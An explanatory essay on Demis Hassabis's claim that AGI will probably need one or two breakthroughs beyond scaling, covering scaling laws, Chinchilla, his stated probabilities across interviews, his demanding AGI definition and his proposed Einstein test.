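# Demis Hassabis's claim that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs beyond scaling

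## Hassabis, DeepMind and what scaling means

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, first as an independent company and later inside Google. In many interviews he has argued that scaling today's AI models will probably not be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He thinks the field will probably need one or two more breakthroughs. AI researchers use "scaling" to mean improving a model by increasing its computing power, training data and size.

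Hassabis was born in London in 1976 and was a chess prodigy, at one time the second highest-rated player in the world under 14, according to *AlphaZero Creator Demis Hassabis Wins Nobel Prize For Chemistry*. The Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) credits him with coding the video game Theme Park at 17 and founding a game studio, Elixir, after a computer science degree at Cambridge. Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* lists a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London from 2005 to 2009 and a research fellowship at UCL, MIT and Harvard the year after.

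Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for around $650 million and merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, according to Reuters's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* (2026). Hassabis became chief executive of the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind. Since August 2026 he has been its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

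Hassabis's interviews count as evidence because of this career. He led one of the world's foremost AI laboratories for sixteen years, and he is the last-listed author on the papers about its two best-known game-playing systems. When he told an interviewer what AI still lacked, he was describing a gap that his own staff were working on. But the interviews are loose evidence, because a spoken answer is seldom as exact as a paper, and from 2014 he spoke for a company with products to sell. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), but those conversations began only as ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Interviews and papers from the 2010s are better evidence of what he believed in that decade.

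### Neural networks and the game-playing systems

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on. The weights are the network's parameters, and they start at random values. To train the network, a program feeds it an example, measures the error of its output (the loss), shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

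Almost all of today's language models are transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each piece of text, a transformer calculates which earlier pieces are relevant to it and mixes in information from them. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the model practises predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded actions more likely, so it needs no text to imitate.

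DeepMind made its name with reinforcement learning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its Go program AlphaGo, which used one kind of network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo learned at first from databases of human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor AlphaZero, which started with only the rules. For any board position, a single network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search used those numbers to explore likely continuations and choose a move. The program played against itself, and training pushed the network's probabilities towards the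 moves the search had preferred and its estimates towards the results of the games. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was superhuman at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero's training used an enormous amount of compute by the standards of 2017, although the position counts support the common view that it was a triumph of clever design over brute force. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the self-play games. Gwern Branwen (2020) noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that made scaling famous, took only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, the version between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepMind was using large amounts of compute before most of the field, but it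 disagreed with the scalers about what the compute should be for.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. The version that shaped the field came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI. They trained many transformers, varying the number of parameters, the amount of text and the shape of the network, and recorded the loss on text held back from training. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

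When the researchers split each compute budget in the best way between a bigger model and more text, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network, such as the ratio of its width to its depth, made very little difference, which encouraged people to think that size is what matters.

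Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is an 11 per cent reduction. A hundred times the compute reduces the loss by about 21 per cent, and halving it takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula gives a loss near 1.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 17 per cent for the correct next token. With ten times the compute, the loss would be 1.57 and the typical probability 21 per cent.

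Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged these diminishing returns but gave a reason to think that the percentages understate the gain. Natural language is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss to zero, and the power law must level off at some floor above it. The distance to that floor is what matters, and a small drop in total loss can close a large part of it. Textbooks now include the floor in the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, gives L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer adds. The book treats the law as a local fit to experiments rather than a theorem, since different experiments give different slopes.

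Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to spend a budget, and here DeepMind corrected them. On their figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed that pattern, and most large models up to 2022 trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind to check the advice. They used a simple accounting rule for compute:

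C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running a token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six. With C fixed, every increase in N has to come out of D. The researchers then fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

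where E stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, the middle term for the error due to a finite model and the last for the error due to finite training. A very large model that sees little text has a small middle term and a big last one. The best split lay close to even: N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of C, so ten times the compute should buy a model about three times larger with about three times the text.

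Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, with the same compute budget. The sizes and scores below are theirs, and the compute column is calculated with the rule of six. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
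|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 20 | 67.6% |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the earlier error to how Kaplan's team scheduled the learning rate. The team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run and had read off losses partway through. A run scheduled to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so the fits underestimated what training on less text could do. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

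The DeepMind result also has weaknesses. Only two of its runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, were comparable at large scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the reported confidence intervals, one of which looks suspiciously narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. These problems don't affect the comparison in the table, where a smaller model trained on more text did better on nearly every test.

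Chinchilla matters to Hassabis's claim in two ways. It made a clear gain by dividing a fixed compute budget better between model size and training text, so even within the scaling programme some of the progress came from ideas. Its rule for dividing that budget also meant that further scaling would need much more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that for a trillion parameters to be the optimal model size, training would take about 21 trillion tokens and 220 times Gopher's compute.

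### Lower error and new abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not what it will be able to do, because the loss is an average over every token and most tokens don't require any difficult ability to predict. Branwen compares a model that understands which pronoun goes with a character's name to one that picks "he" or "she" at random. A reader would notice the difference immediately, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model could gain an ability like that while its loss curve stayed as smooth as before.

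Kaplan and colleagues raised the same problem in their discussion. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, a smooth total that doesn't show which inventions produced it, and they left open whether further reductions in the loss would improve performance on useful tasks.

Chinchilla's results show that the relation between text prediction and test scores is uneven. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On a separate collection of 62 tasks, it did worse on mathematical induction and logical arguments. Single subjects are noisy, so the pattern may be partly chance. Still, someone who knew only that Chinchilla predicted text better would not have guessed where it would fall behind. A panel of 73 forecasters also misjudged test scores, predicting that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4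 per cent. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

Enthusiasts answer with what Branwen calls the pretraining thesis. Once a model has mastered spelling, grammar and common associations, its remaining errors are in predictions that require a grasp of cause and effect or of what a character in a story knows. To reduce the loss far enough, the model has to acquire those skills. Branwen had long found this argument too much like a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might use its growing capacity to memorise facts. GPT-3 went a long way towards convincing him, but he said he did not know what a model with a loss about 30 per cent lower would learn, and knew of nobody who did.

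The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that the loss would keep falling but argued that little would follow from this. It predicted that bigger models would be no smarter than GPT-3 in any way that mattered, though they might one day serve as sub-systems of an AGI. Later models can do a great deal that GPT-3 could not, but they have also had kinds of training that GPT-3 lacked, so the prediction about size alone is hard to judge.

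Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that an experiment could contradict the claim that error falls as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities will emerge as error falls, because the second claim doesn't specify which abilities or when. People who doubt scaling have the same problem. To show that scaling will never produce some missing ability, they would have to know how low the error must fall before that ability should appear.

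### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Branwen named the two sides of this argument in an essay first published in May 2020, around the time of GPT-3's release. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data. He compared this to the human brain, which resembles a scaled-up primate brain. He thought OpenAI was betting the company on the strong scaling hypothesis.

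The weak scaling hypothesis was his label for the view at DeepMind. There, he wrote, researchers believed that AGI required them to "find the right algorithms", in effect rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, with a piece for memory, a piece for exploration, a piece for modelling the world. Each piece would be large and expensive, and each could scale once it existed. But somebody had to invent it first. On this view compute is mainly a better instrument for finding algorithms, which would explain both DeepMind's interest in neuroscience and its willingness to spend heavily once it had something like AlphaZero that rewarded more compute. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also write of a weak and a strong version, but they mean the power law for error and the emergence of abilities.)

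Branwen was an outsider who admired OpenAI's bet. His sketch is an interpretation of DeepMind's culture in 2020 and can't replace what its leaders said. The contrast is also easy to exaggerate. The strong form applies only once researchers have found an architecture that scales. Someone who thinks the transformer is almost that architecture, but lacks a part, could accept everything else in the strong form and still expect to need a breakthrough. Pure scaling, the view that known methods will reach AGI with no further major idea, is narrower because it adds that researchers have already found the architecture.

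Branwen also doubted that DeepMind had the conviction to build a model like GPT-3. In 2021 DeepMind announced Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. This weakens his forecast more than his claim that DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis, since that hypothesis always allowed for making a good component as large as the budget permits.

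## What Hassabis claims and how confident he is

Hassabis agrees with the advocates of scaling on most points. His position comes down to four propositions:

- AGI will need large foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, as Google does with Gemini.
- Developers should scale these models as far as they can.
- Scaling existing ideas might be enough to reach AGI.
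- AGI will more probably need one or two big innovations as well.

He states the first two flatly. The last two are competing answers to a question he considers open, and he leans towards AGI needing more than scaling.

He explained his view most fully in a live podcast recording with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) is a lightly edited transcript. Kantrowitz raised a sceptic's complaint that developers have piled tricks on top of language models, and that a model that searches the web still doesn't remember what it finds. Hassabis replied that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" and named some candidates, including better memory, long-term planning and continual learning (learning and retaining new things after training ends). He then described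 one camp that expects scaling up existing ideas and technologies to supply what is missing, and another that expects AGI to also need one or two "really big, insightful innovations". He said it remained to be seen who was right, but "probably, if you were to push me, I would be in the latter camp".

He had said much the same a month earlier at a summit in San Francisco, which the news site Axios covered in *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). His "guess" was that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo. He suspected that, in hindsight, people would find that these "were still required, in addition to scaling".

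That formulation is hard to check because laboratories are pursuing scaling and new ideas at the same time. If the first AGI contains a new kind of memory, its builders will have used a breakthrough, but a larger model without one might have reached AGI a few years later. Whether scaling is enough also depends on the budget. A language model's loss falls so slowly as compute grows that scaling could be enough in principle and still cost more than anyone can pay. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in both interviews, so he was probably asking whether scaling would be enough to reach it in roughly that time.

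### How sure he is

In an earlier interview with Kantrowitz, alongside Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Hassabis said only that AGI "may require" one or two new breakthroughs. On DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, according to a transcript on the website Versolexis, he said that about half of the laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and he bet that AGI would need both.

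Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang at Davos, reports that he also gave 50/50 odds on whether transformers alone will reach AGI. It quotes him as imagining one or two further breakthroughs, or possibly a few more but fewer than five. A summary is weaker evidence than a transcript, but he gave the same odds on the 20VC podcast in April 2026. In the transcript on Versolexis, he says there "might be a 50/50 chance" that something is missing that will take a breakthrough. That transcript has faults, such as assigning part of the host's welcome to Hassabis. But the news site The Decoder, in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, quotes other sentences from the episode in almost identical words, so the transcript is probably close to what he said.

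| Record | His view on whether AGI needs a breakthrough | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kantrowitz, interview with Brin | "may require" one or two | Possible |
| Axios, December 2025 | "My guess", "I suspect" | More likely than not |
| Versolexis, DeepMind podcast, December 2025 | "My betting is you're going to need both" | More likely than not |
| Kantrowitz, Davos, January 2026 | "probably, if you were to push me" | More likely than not |
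| Stellar Moments, Bloomberg interview, January 2026 | 50/50 on transformers alone | Even |
| Versolexis, 20VC podcast, April 2026 | "might be a 50/50 chance" | Even |

Taken literally, his two answers at Davos conflict. If transformers alone have an even chance of reaching AGI, then all existing ideas together, which also include DeepMind methods such as AlphaGo's search, must have at least an even chance. Yet he told Kantrowitz in the same week that existing ideas would probably not be enough. Most likely, he is close to even on both questions and doesn't choose his words to the nearest few per cent. A probability of 50 to 60 per cent that AGI needs a breakthrough would fit every row of the table.

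A forecast like that is hard to refute. If somebody reaches AGI by scaling alone, a person who gave that outcome a 45 per cent chance was not far wrong. But Hassabis's view is incompatible with near-certainty either way about whether known methods will suffice.

In the April interview he also said, without hedging, that "some big things" were missing, including continual learning. He has no doubt that today's systems lack this ability, but he may be unsure whether supplying it will take an idea as big as the transformer or only an extension of known methods. That would be consistent with even odds. At Davos he pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had learned on top of what it already knew, though only within a game, and he wondered whether DeepMind could combine such methods with foundation models.

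This explanation works only up to a point. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that learning is almost a defining feature of AGI, and that the technique for letting a model change as people use it "has not been cracked yet". If both are true, AGI very probably needs at least one new idea, and even odds make sense only if that idea may turn out to be a modest one.

His later interviews don't resolve this. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He may think that fewer breakthroughs remain, or only that researchers will make them sooner.

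### Key component or only component

Hassabis is much surer that AGI will need foundation models. At Davos he said he was sure that the final AGI systems would need them as "the key component", whichever camp was right. He contrasted his view with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who regards large language models as a dead end. Hassabis thought the only debate was whether foundation models were a key component of AGI or the only one.

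DeepMind's game-playing systems show what he means by a component. AlphaZero's neural network was essential, but the system also relied on a separate search. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was very interested in such hybrids and gave AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve as examples. AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary methods. It generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies those again.

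It isn't always clear where one component ends and another begins. Developers already surround language models with ordinary code that lets the models search the web or run programs. If an AGI consisted of a foundation model and code of that sort, people would disagree about whether the model was the whole system. When Kantrowitz asked whether a model with a lot of hard-coded parts could count as AGI, Hassabis said no, then added that it depended on what "a lot" meant.

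Hassabis also tends to treat whether AGI needs more than one component and whether it needs a breakthrough as the same question, but either could be true without the other. If researchers found a way for Gemini to keep learning after training, the result could be an AGI made of one foundation model, even though it had needed a new idea. He told Kantrowitz that DeepMind plans to eventually merge its work on video and images into one model, so the same could happen with a world model (a learned internal simulation that predicts how an environment will change). Conversely, a language model joined to a search like AlphaGo's would have two components, both of them existing ideas.

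Hassabis bases his argument that AGI needs foundation models on their record. He said in April that they do impressive things and still improve with scale, so he expects researchers to build on them, not replace them. This is a good reason to expect the first AGI to contain one, but a weaker reason to think AGI requires one. In the same interview he called the human brain the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and the brain reached general intelligence without training on text from the internet. He also has an interest in AGI needing both foundation models and new breakthroughs, since Google sells access to the models and he told the 20VC audience that he would back his own laboratory to make any missing breakthroughs.

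### Whether progress has stalled

Hassabis expects scaling alone to fall short of AGI, but he does not think it has stopped working. When Kantrowitz asked about the worry, common a year earlier, that progress was tailing off, Hassabis said that people inside DeepMind had never shared it. He granted some truth to fears that developers would run out of data, but said they could get more out of existing architectures and data than critics had expected. He saw room for improvement in pre-training, in the training that follows it, and in "thinking", where a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

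By April he was describing diminishing returns. He said that each early generation of large language models had almost doubled in performance, that this had to slow, and that the returns from scaling were now smaller than at the start but "still very substantial". He didn't say how he measured performance, so nobody can check the doubling, but the general picture fits the scaling laws. He also said that it was getting harder to get the same gains from the same ideas, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would pull ahead. In January he had stressed how much room for improvement was left. Both can be true, but the April message suits his interests because he runs a laboratory that prides itself on invention.

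Kantrowitz recounts in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that he also asked Hassabis about a possible collapse of the AI business. In his scenario, training runs might produce limited returns and small models might make AI as cheap as web search, and the industry's huge spending on infrastructure would then become useless. Hassabis found this plausible but unlikely. He was judging the whole scenario, so his answer is not an estimate of how likely limited returns from training runs are.

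In the interview with Brin, Hassabis said that AGI needs both scaling and new ideas, and that developers should scale "to the maximum". In April he called compute the biggest bottleneck and gave two reasons: bigger models are more capable, and researchers need compute for experiments, because an idea that works in a small test may fail in the main system. The second reason closely matches Branwen's weak scaling hypothesis, but Hassabis goes beyond that hypothesis by also expecting gains from size itself.

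### Where scaling ends and invention begins

The choice between two camps makes sense only if people can tell them apart, and Hassabis treats scaling and innovation as overlapping. "When I say scaling up, that also involves innovation," he told Kantrowitz. At the Axios summit he said that innovation goes on all the time, including in the scaling of existing techniques, but that by a breakthrough he meant something on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo. Scaling, as he uses the term, therefore includes any number of smaller inventions.

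A developer might add code and mathematics to the training data and remove repeated web pages, while keeping the model's size and compute the same. Strictly, this is an innovation because nothing has got bigger, but it has the same effect as more compute. With the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues, a mixture that cut the loss by 5 per cent would be equivalent to using about 2.8 times the compute, because (1/0.95)^(1/0.050) ≈ 2.8. Chinchilla's better split between model size and training text was a gain of this type. A developer without it could have reached the same loss by using more compute, so it is reasonable for Hassabis to count such work as scaling.

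The case is harder when the mixture includes a new kind of data. A model that learned from video to predict the results of its own actions might gain an ability that no amount of text would have given it. The developer would have changed only the data, but that ability could be one of those Hassabis says are missing.

Work on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, can also count as either scaling or a breakthrough. In standard attention, each token is compared with every earlier token, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million tokens. If each token were compared with only a thousand others, a million tokens would take about a billion comparisons, or 500 times fewer. This saving seems only to let developers do more of the same, but Hassabis included "more efficient context windows" in his Davos list of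 possible breakthroughs (a context window is the text a model can take into account at once). He wanted systems to store only what is important, as he says the brain does.

So it matters how a method picks the thousand tokens. Always taking the most recent ones would save money but lose information. A method that learned which facts would still be useful months later would come close to a new kind of memory, and researchers could arrive at it while trying to save money.

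Reinforcement learning on top of a pre-trained model is the most awkward example. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check and rewards correct answers. This teaches the model to reason at length before it answers, and the result is called a reasoning model. Neither ingredient was new, since DeepMind had used reinforcement learning for AlphaGo and OpenAI had pre-trained GPT-3. Yet reasoning models solve problems that earlier models couldn't, which is the kind of gain people expect from a breakthrough. Someone who argued in 2020 that scaling up GPT-3's method would be enough to reach AGI can't count reasoning models as evidence for that view. By January 2026 Hassabis was listing "thinking" among the techniques "we already know about".

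The line between scaling and breakthroughs therefore moves with time. Once an idea works, it becomes an existing technique, and enlarging it counts as scaling. Hassabis gave his December guess "from my vantage point now", and it covered only breakthroughs still to come. If he has since become slightly more confident that existing ideas will suffice, that may be because there are now more of them. Testing his claim means comparing later systems with the techniques available when he made it.

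One workable test for telling a breakthrough from scaling is whether the old method, with more compute, could have achieved the same result at an affordable cost. Chinchilla's gain counts as scaling by this test. Continual learning in the full sense appears to count as a breakthrough, because a model whose parameters stay fixed after training will not change however large it is. But a fixed model with a very long context window might imitate lasting learning well enough for most purposes. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that "ideally" the model itself would change, which leaves open whether AGI requires it.

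### How reports change the claim

Journalists and summarisers tend to leave out the probability Hassabis attaches to his claim. The Decoder reported, from the 20VC episode, that reaching AGI "still requires several major advances", and listed continual learning, planning, memory and consistency. Hassabis did list all of these as missing, but the article omits that he gave even odds on whether AI still needs breakthroughs.

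*How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*, TeamDay's summary of the Axios recording, includes in its list of insights that scaling alone "probably" won't reach AGI. Its closing paragraph drops the hedge and states that Hassabis "says 1-2 transformer-level breakthroughs are still required".

DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT gibi büyük dil modelleriyle AGI'a ulaşılabilir mi?*, from a Turkish technology site, reports a stronger version of the claim. Its headline gives Hassabis's answer to whether large language models such as ChatGPT can reach AGI as "no". According to the article, he thinks these models lack a real world model and don't understand cause and effect. This version has some basis, since he told Kantrowitz that world models would be essential for AGI. But a flat "no" is closer to LeCun's position. Hassabis said at Davos that foundation models would be the key component of AGI and might be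 the only one.

Paraphrase can also make it seem that Hassabis no longer expects to need a breakthrough. Reporting on a May 2026 interview, Axios, in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), attributed his shorter forecast for AGI to growing confidence that the industry had found "the right technical path". But the supporting quotes from him are about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and how useful they will be in another year. He could believe that the path is right and still expect AGI to need a new idea.

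## The standard of AGI behind the claim

Whether scaling is enough depends on how AGI is defined, and Hassabis sets a very high standard. He told Kantrowitz at Davos that AGI needs every human cognitive capability, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, a new theory of physics as Einstein did, or a new genre of art as Picasso did. He then added physical intelligence, pointing to the elite athletes who were in Davos that week, and said robotics was still a long way from matching it. He may not always include physical intelligence in the standard. In the profile that Mint published in October 2026, he describes AGI only as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain.

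No single person meets this standard. Einstein, for example, didn't compose like Mozart. Hassabis bases it on everything that human brains have achieved. Kantrowitz objected that a system with all these abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have invented new theories, and he reserves "superintelligence" for feats that no brain can manage, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately, but one system with all of them would surpass everyone who has ever lived. *The Einstein Test* (2025), a preprint that proposes a test like his, treats the ability to reproduce celebrated human breakthroughs as a strong sign of superintelligence.

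Hassabis described a more modest standard in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. He accepted that every finite system must specialise to some degree, and said the brain's potential to learn almost anything is what matters. On this reading, an AGI could become an Einstein or a Mozart with the right training, but wouldn't need to be both at once.

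### The dispute with Sam Altman

Kantrowitz also asked Hassabis about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had called AGI under-defined and wished that everyone could agree the field had "whooshed by" it and was now heading for superintelligence. Hassabis replied "absolutely not". He didn't want AGI to become "a marketing term for commercial gain", and he said it had always had a scientific definition.

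Altman is right that the term is loose. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team that included co-founder Shane Legg, compares nine existing definitions before offering its own. Hassabis has a better case that his own standard has been consistent. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes him as saying he "always had as a benchmark for AGI" the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. But that is his recollection, and both men have commercial reasons for their preferences. OpenAI gains if people believe it has already reached AGI, and its competitors gain if people believe the race is still open.

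### The Einstein test

Hassabis illustrates the missing creativity with a thought experiment he calls the Einstein test. A developer would train an AI system only on knowledge from before a certain date, then see whether it could make a discovery that Einstein made later.

Hassabis probably varies the example, since reports of it give different dates. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal profile, gives a cut-off of 1901 and the discoveries Einstein published in 1905. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), about the same profile, gives 1911 and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915. In the conversation with Manyika, the best record of his own wording, Hassabis chose 1910 and general relativity.

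The cut-off date affects what the test measures. By 1901 physicists had Maxwell's equations for light but had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled. A system with that cut-off would have to realise that explaining this required new ideas about space and time. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity and his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A system with the later cut-off would already have the guiding idea of general relativity and would have to find the mathematics to turn it into a theory. It could also check its answer against a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured and which general relativity explains but Newton's theory doesn't.

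Hassabis told Manyika that today's systems would "clearly" fail, but he cited no experiment. Running one is difficult because ordinary language models are trained on text about relativity, and hiding the names doesn't help much. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters was given pairs of rival explanations, mostly from the history of science, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted existing concepts. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent, no better than chance, with the names replaced. But it picked Einstein over his predecessor Lorentz every time in both conditions, because the formula was enough to identify the episode.

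A developer would therefore have to train a new model entirely on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They cite Hassabis's question about general relativity as an inspiration but do not report trying to answer it, and their cut-off is fifteen years too late to test it. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has a more suitable cut-off.

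Models trained on old text also pick up knowledge from after their cut-off, for example through modern footnotes in old books. The developers of the 1913 model check for such leaks by testing it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and looking for correct answers about events after the cut-off. Levine and colleagues' model had picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. In an Einstein test, a single later textbook left in the training data by mistake could invalidate the result.

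The shortage of old text is a bigger problem for using the test to judge scaling. Levine and colleagues trained their model on 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, but at that ratio a trillion would support only about 50 billion parameters, and a cut-off of 1910 would leave less text. If the resulting model failed, a supporter of pure scaling could fairly reply that it was too small.

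The model would also have learned from text alone. Albergotti (2026), in *The link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that Hassabis wants AI to understand "the world of atoms", and suggests that the missing creativity may depend on this understanding, as Einstein's did when he imagined riding on trains near the speed of light. A failure could therefore have several explanations, but a success without leaks would be much more informative because it would show that a fairly small model trained by known methods could invent a theory.

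### Solving problems and posing them

Hassabis distinguishes between solving a posed problem, proposing a conjecture worth proving, and inventing a theory. In February 2026 he said that forming the right questions separates great scientists from good ones, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). In Dublin that October, he said it is harder to formulate the right question than to find the answer, as quoted in ECO's *Hassabis defende que criatividade humana continua essencial na era da IA* (2026).

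His account of how DeepMind chooses its projects helps explain why he draws the line there. He told Manyika that a suitable problem has a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which are plausible, and a clear objective. Proofs fit this description well because a system can try many steps and a program can check the finished argument. But no program can check whether a conjecture is worth proving, which mathematicians judge, sometimes decades later.

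Computers have long produced conjectures. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists programs that did so in graph theory and number theory. Hassabis is asking for something rarer, a conjecture as fruitful as the Riemann hypothesis, which is about prime numbers and has occupied mathematicians since 1859.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They credit AI with solutions, such as predicted protein structures, and with some laws, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter. Their table lists calculus among the human examples of new frameworks, but has only a question mark under AI. They add that the categories overlap. The Schwarzschild metric, for example, is a single solution to Einstein's equations, yet it led physicists to black holes.

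Mathematics offered the main test cases in 2026. By the time of the Davos interview, AI systems had begun to solve some of the hundreds of short, precisely stated problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Hassabis thought this was good work but said that the number solved didn't matter, because solving them was still far from true invention or from what the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could do. This follows from his definition, since Erdős had chosen the questions.

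OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem is a harder case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must remain smooth, or whether its velocity can become infinite at some point. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that Hassabis said in Dublin that such problems are also meant to develop new mathematics along the way, which is sometimes "more valuable than the solution".

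Hassabis described this standard before OpenAI made its claim, so he did not raise it in response to a rival. In a conversation published months earlier, he told Manyika that proposing something like a Millennium Prize problem would be much harder than solving a difficult problem. By that standard, an AI system that settles Navier–Stokes has done the easier task, because people posed the problem.

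His Dublin remark weakens his own distinction, however. If a system has to invent new mathematics to answer an old question, it has done some of the creative work he says AI can't do. Mathematicians could check whether OpenAI's argument contains methods they can use elsewhere. If the argument is correct and does contain such methods, his January statement that systems were "nowhere near" the highest human creativity would be hard to defend for mathematics. The argument would be weaker evidence about AI's creativity in physics or biology. Hassabis pointed out in Dublin that hypotheses in those sciences, unlike proofs, still need to be tested by experiment.

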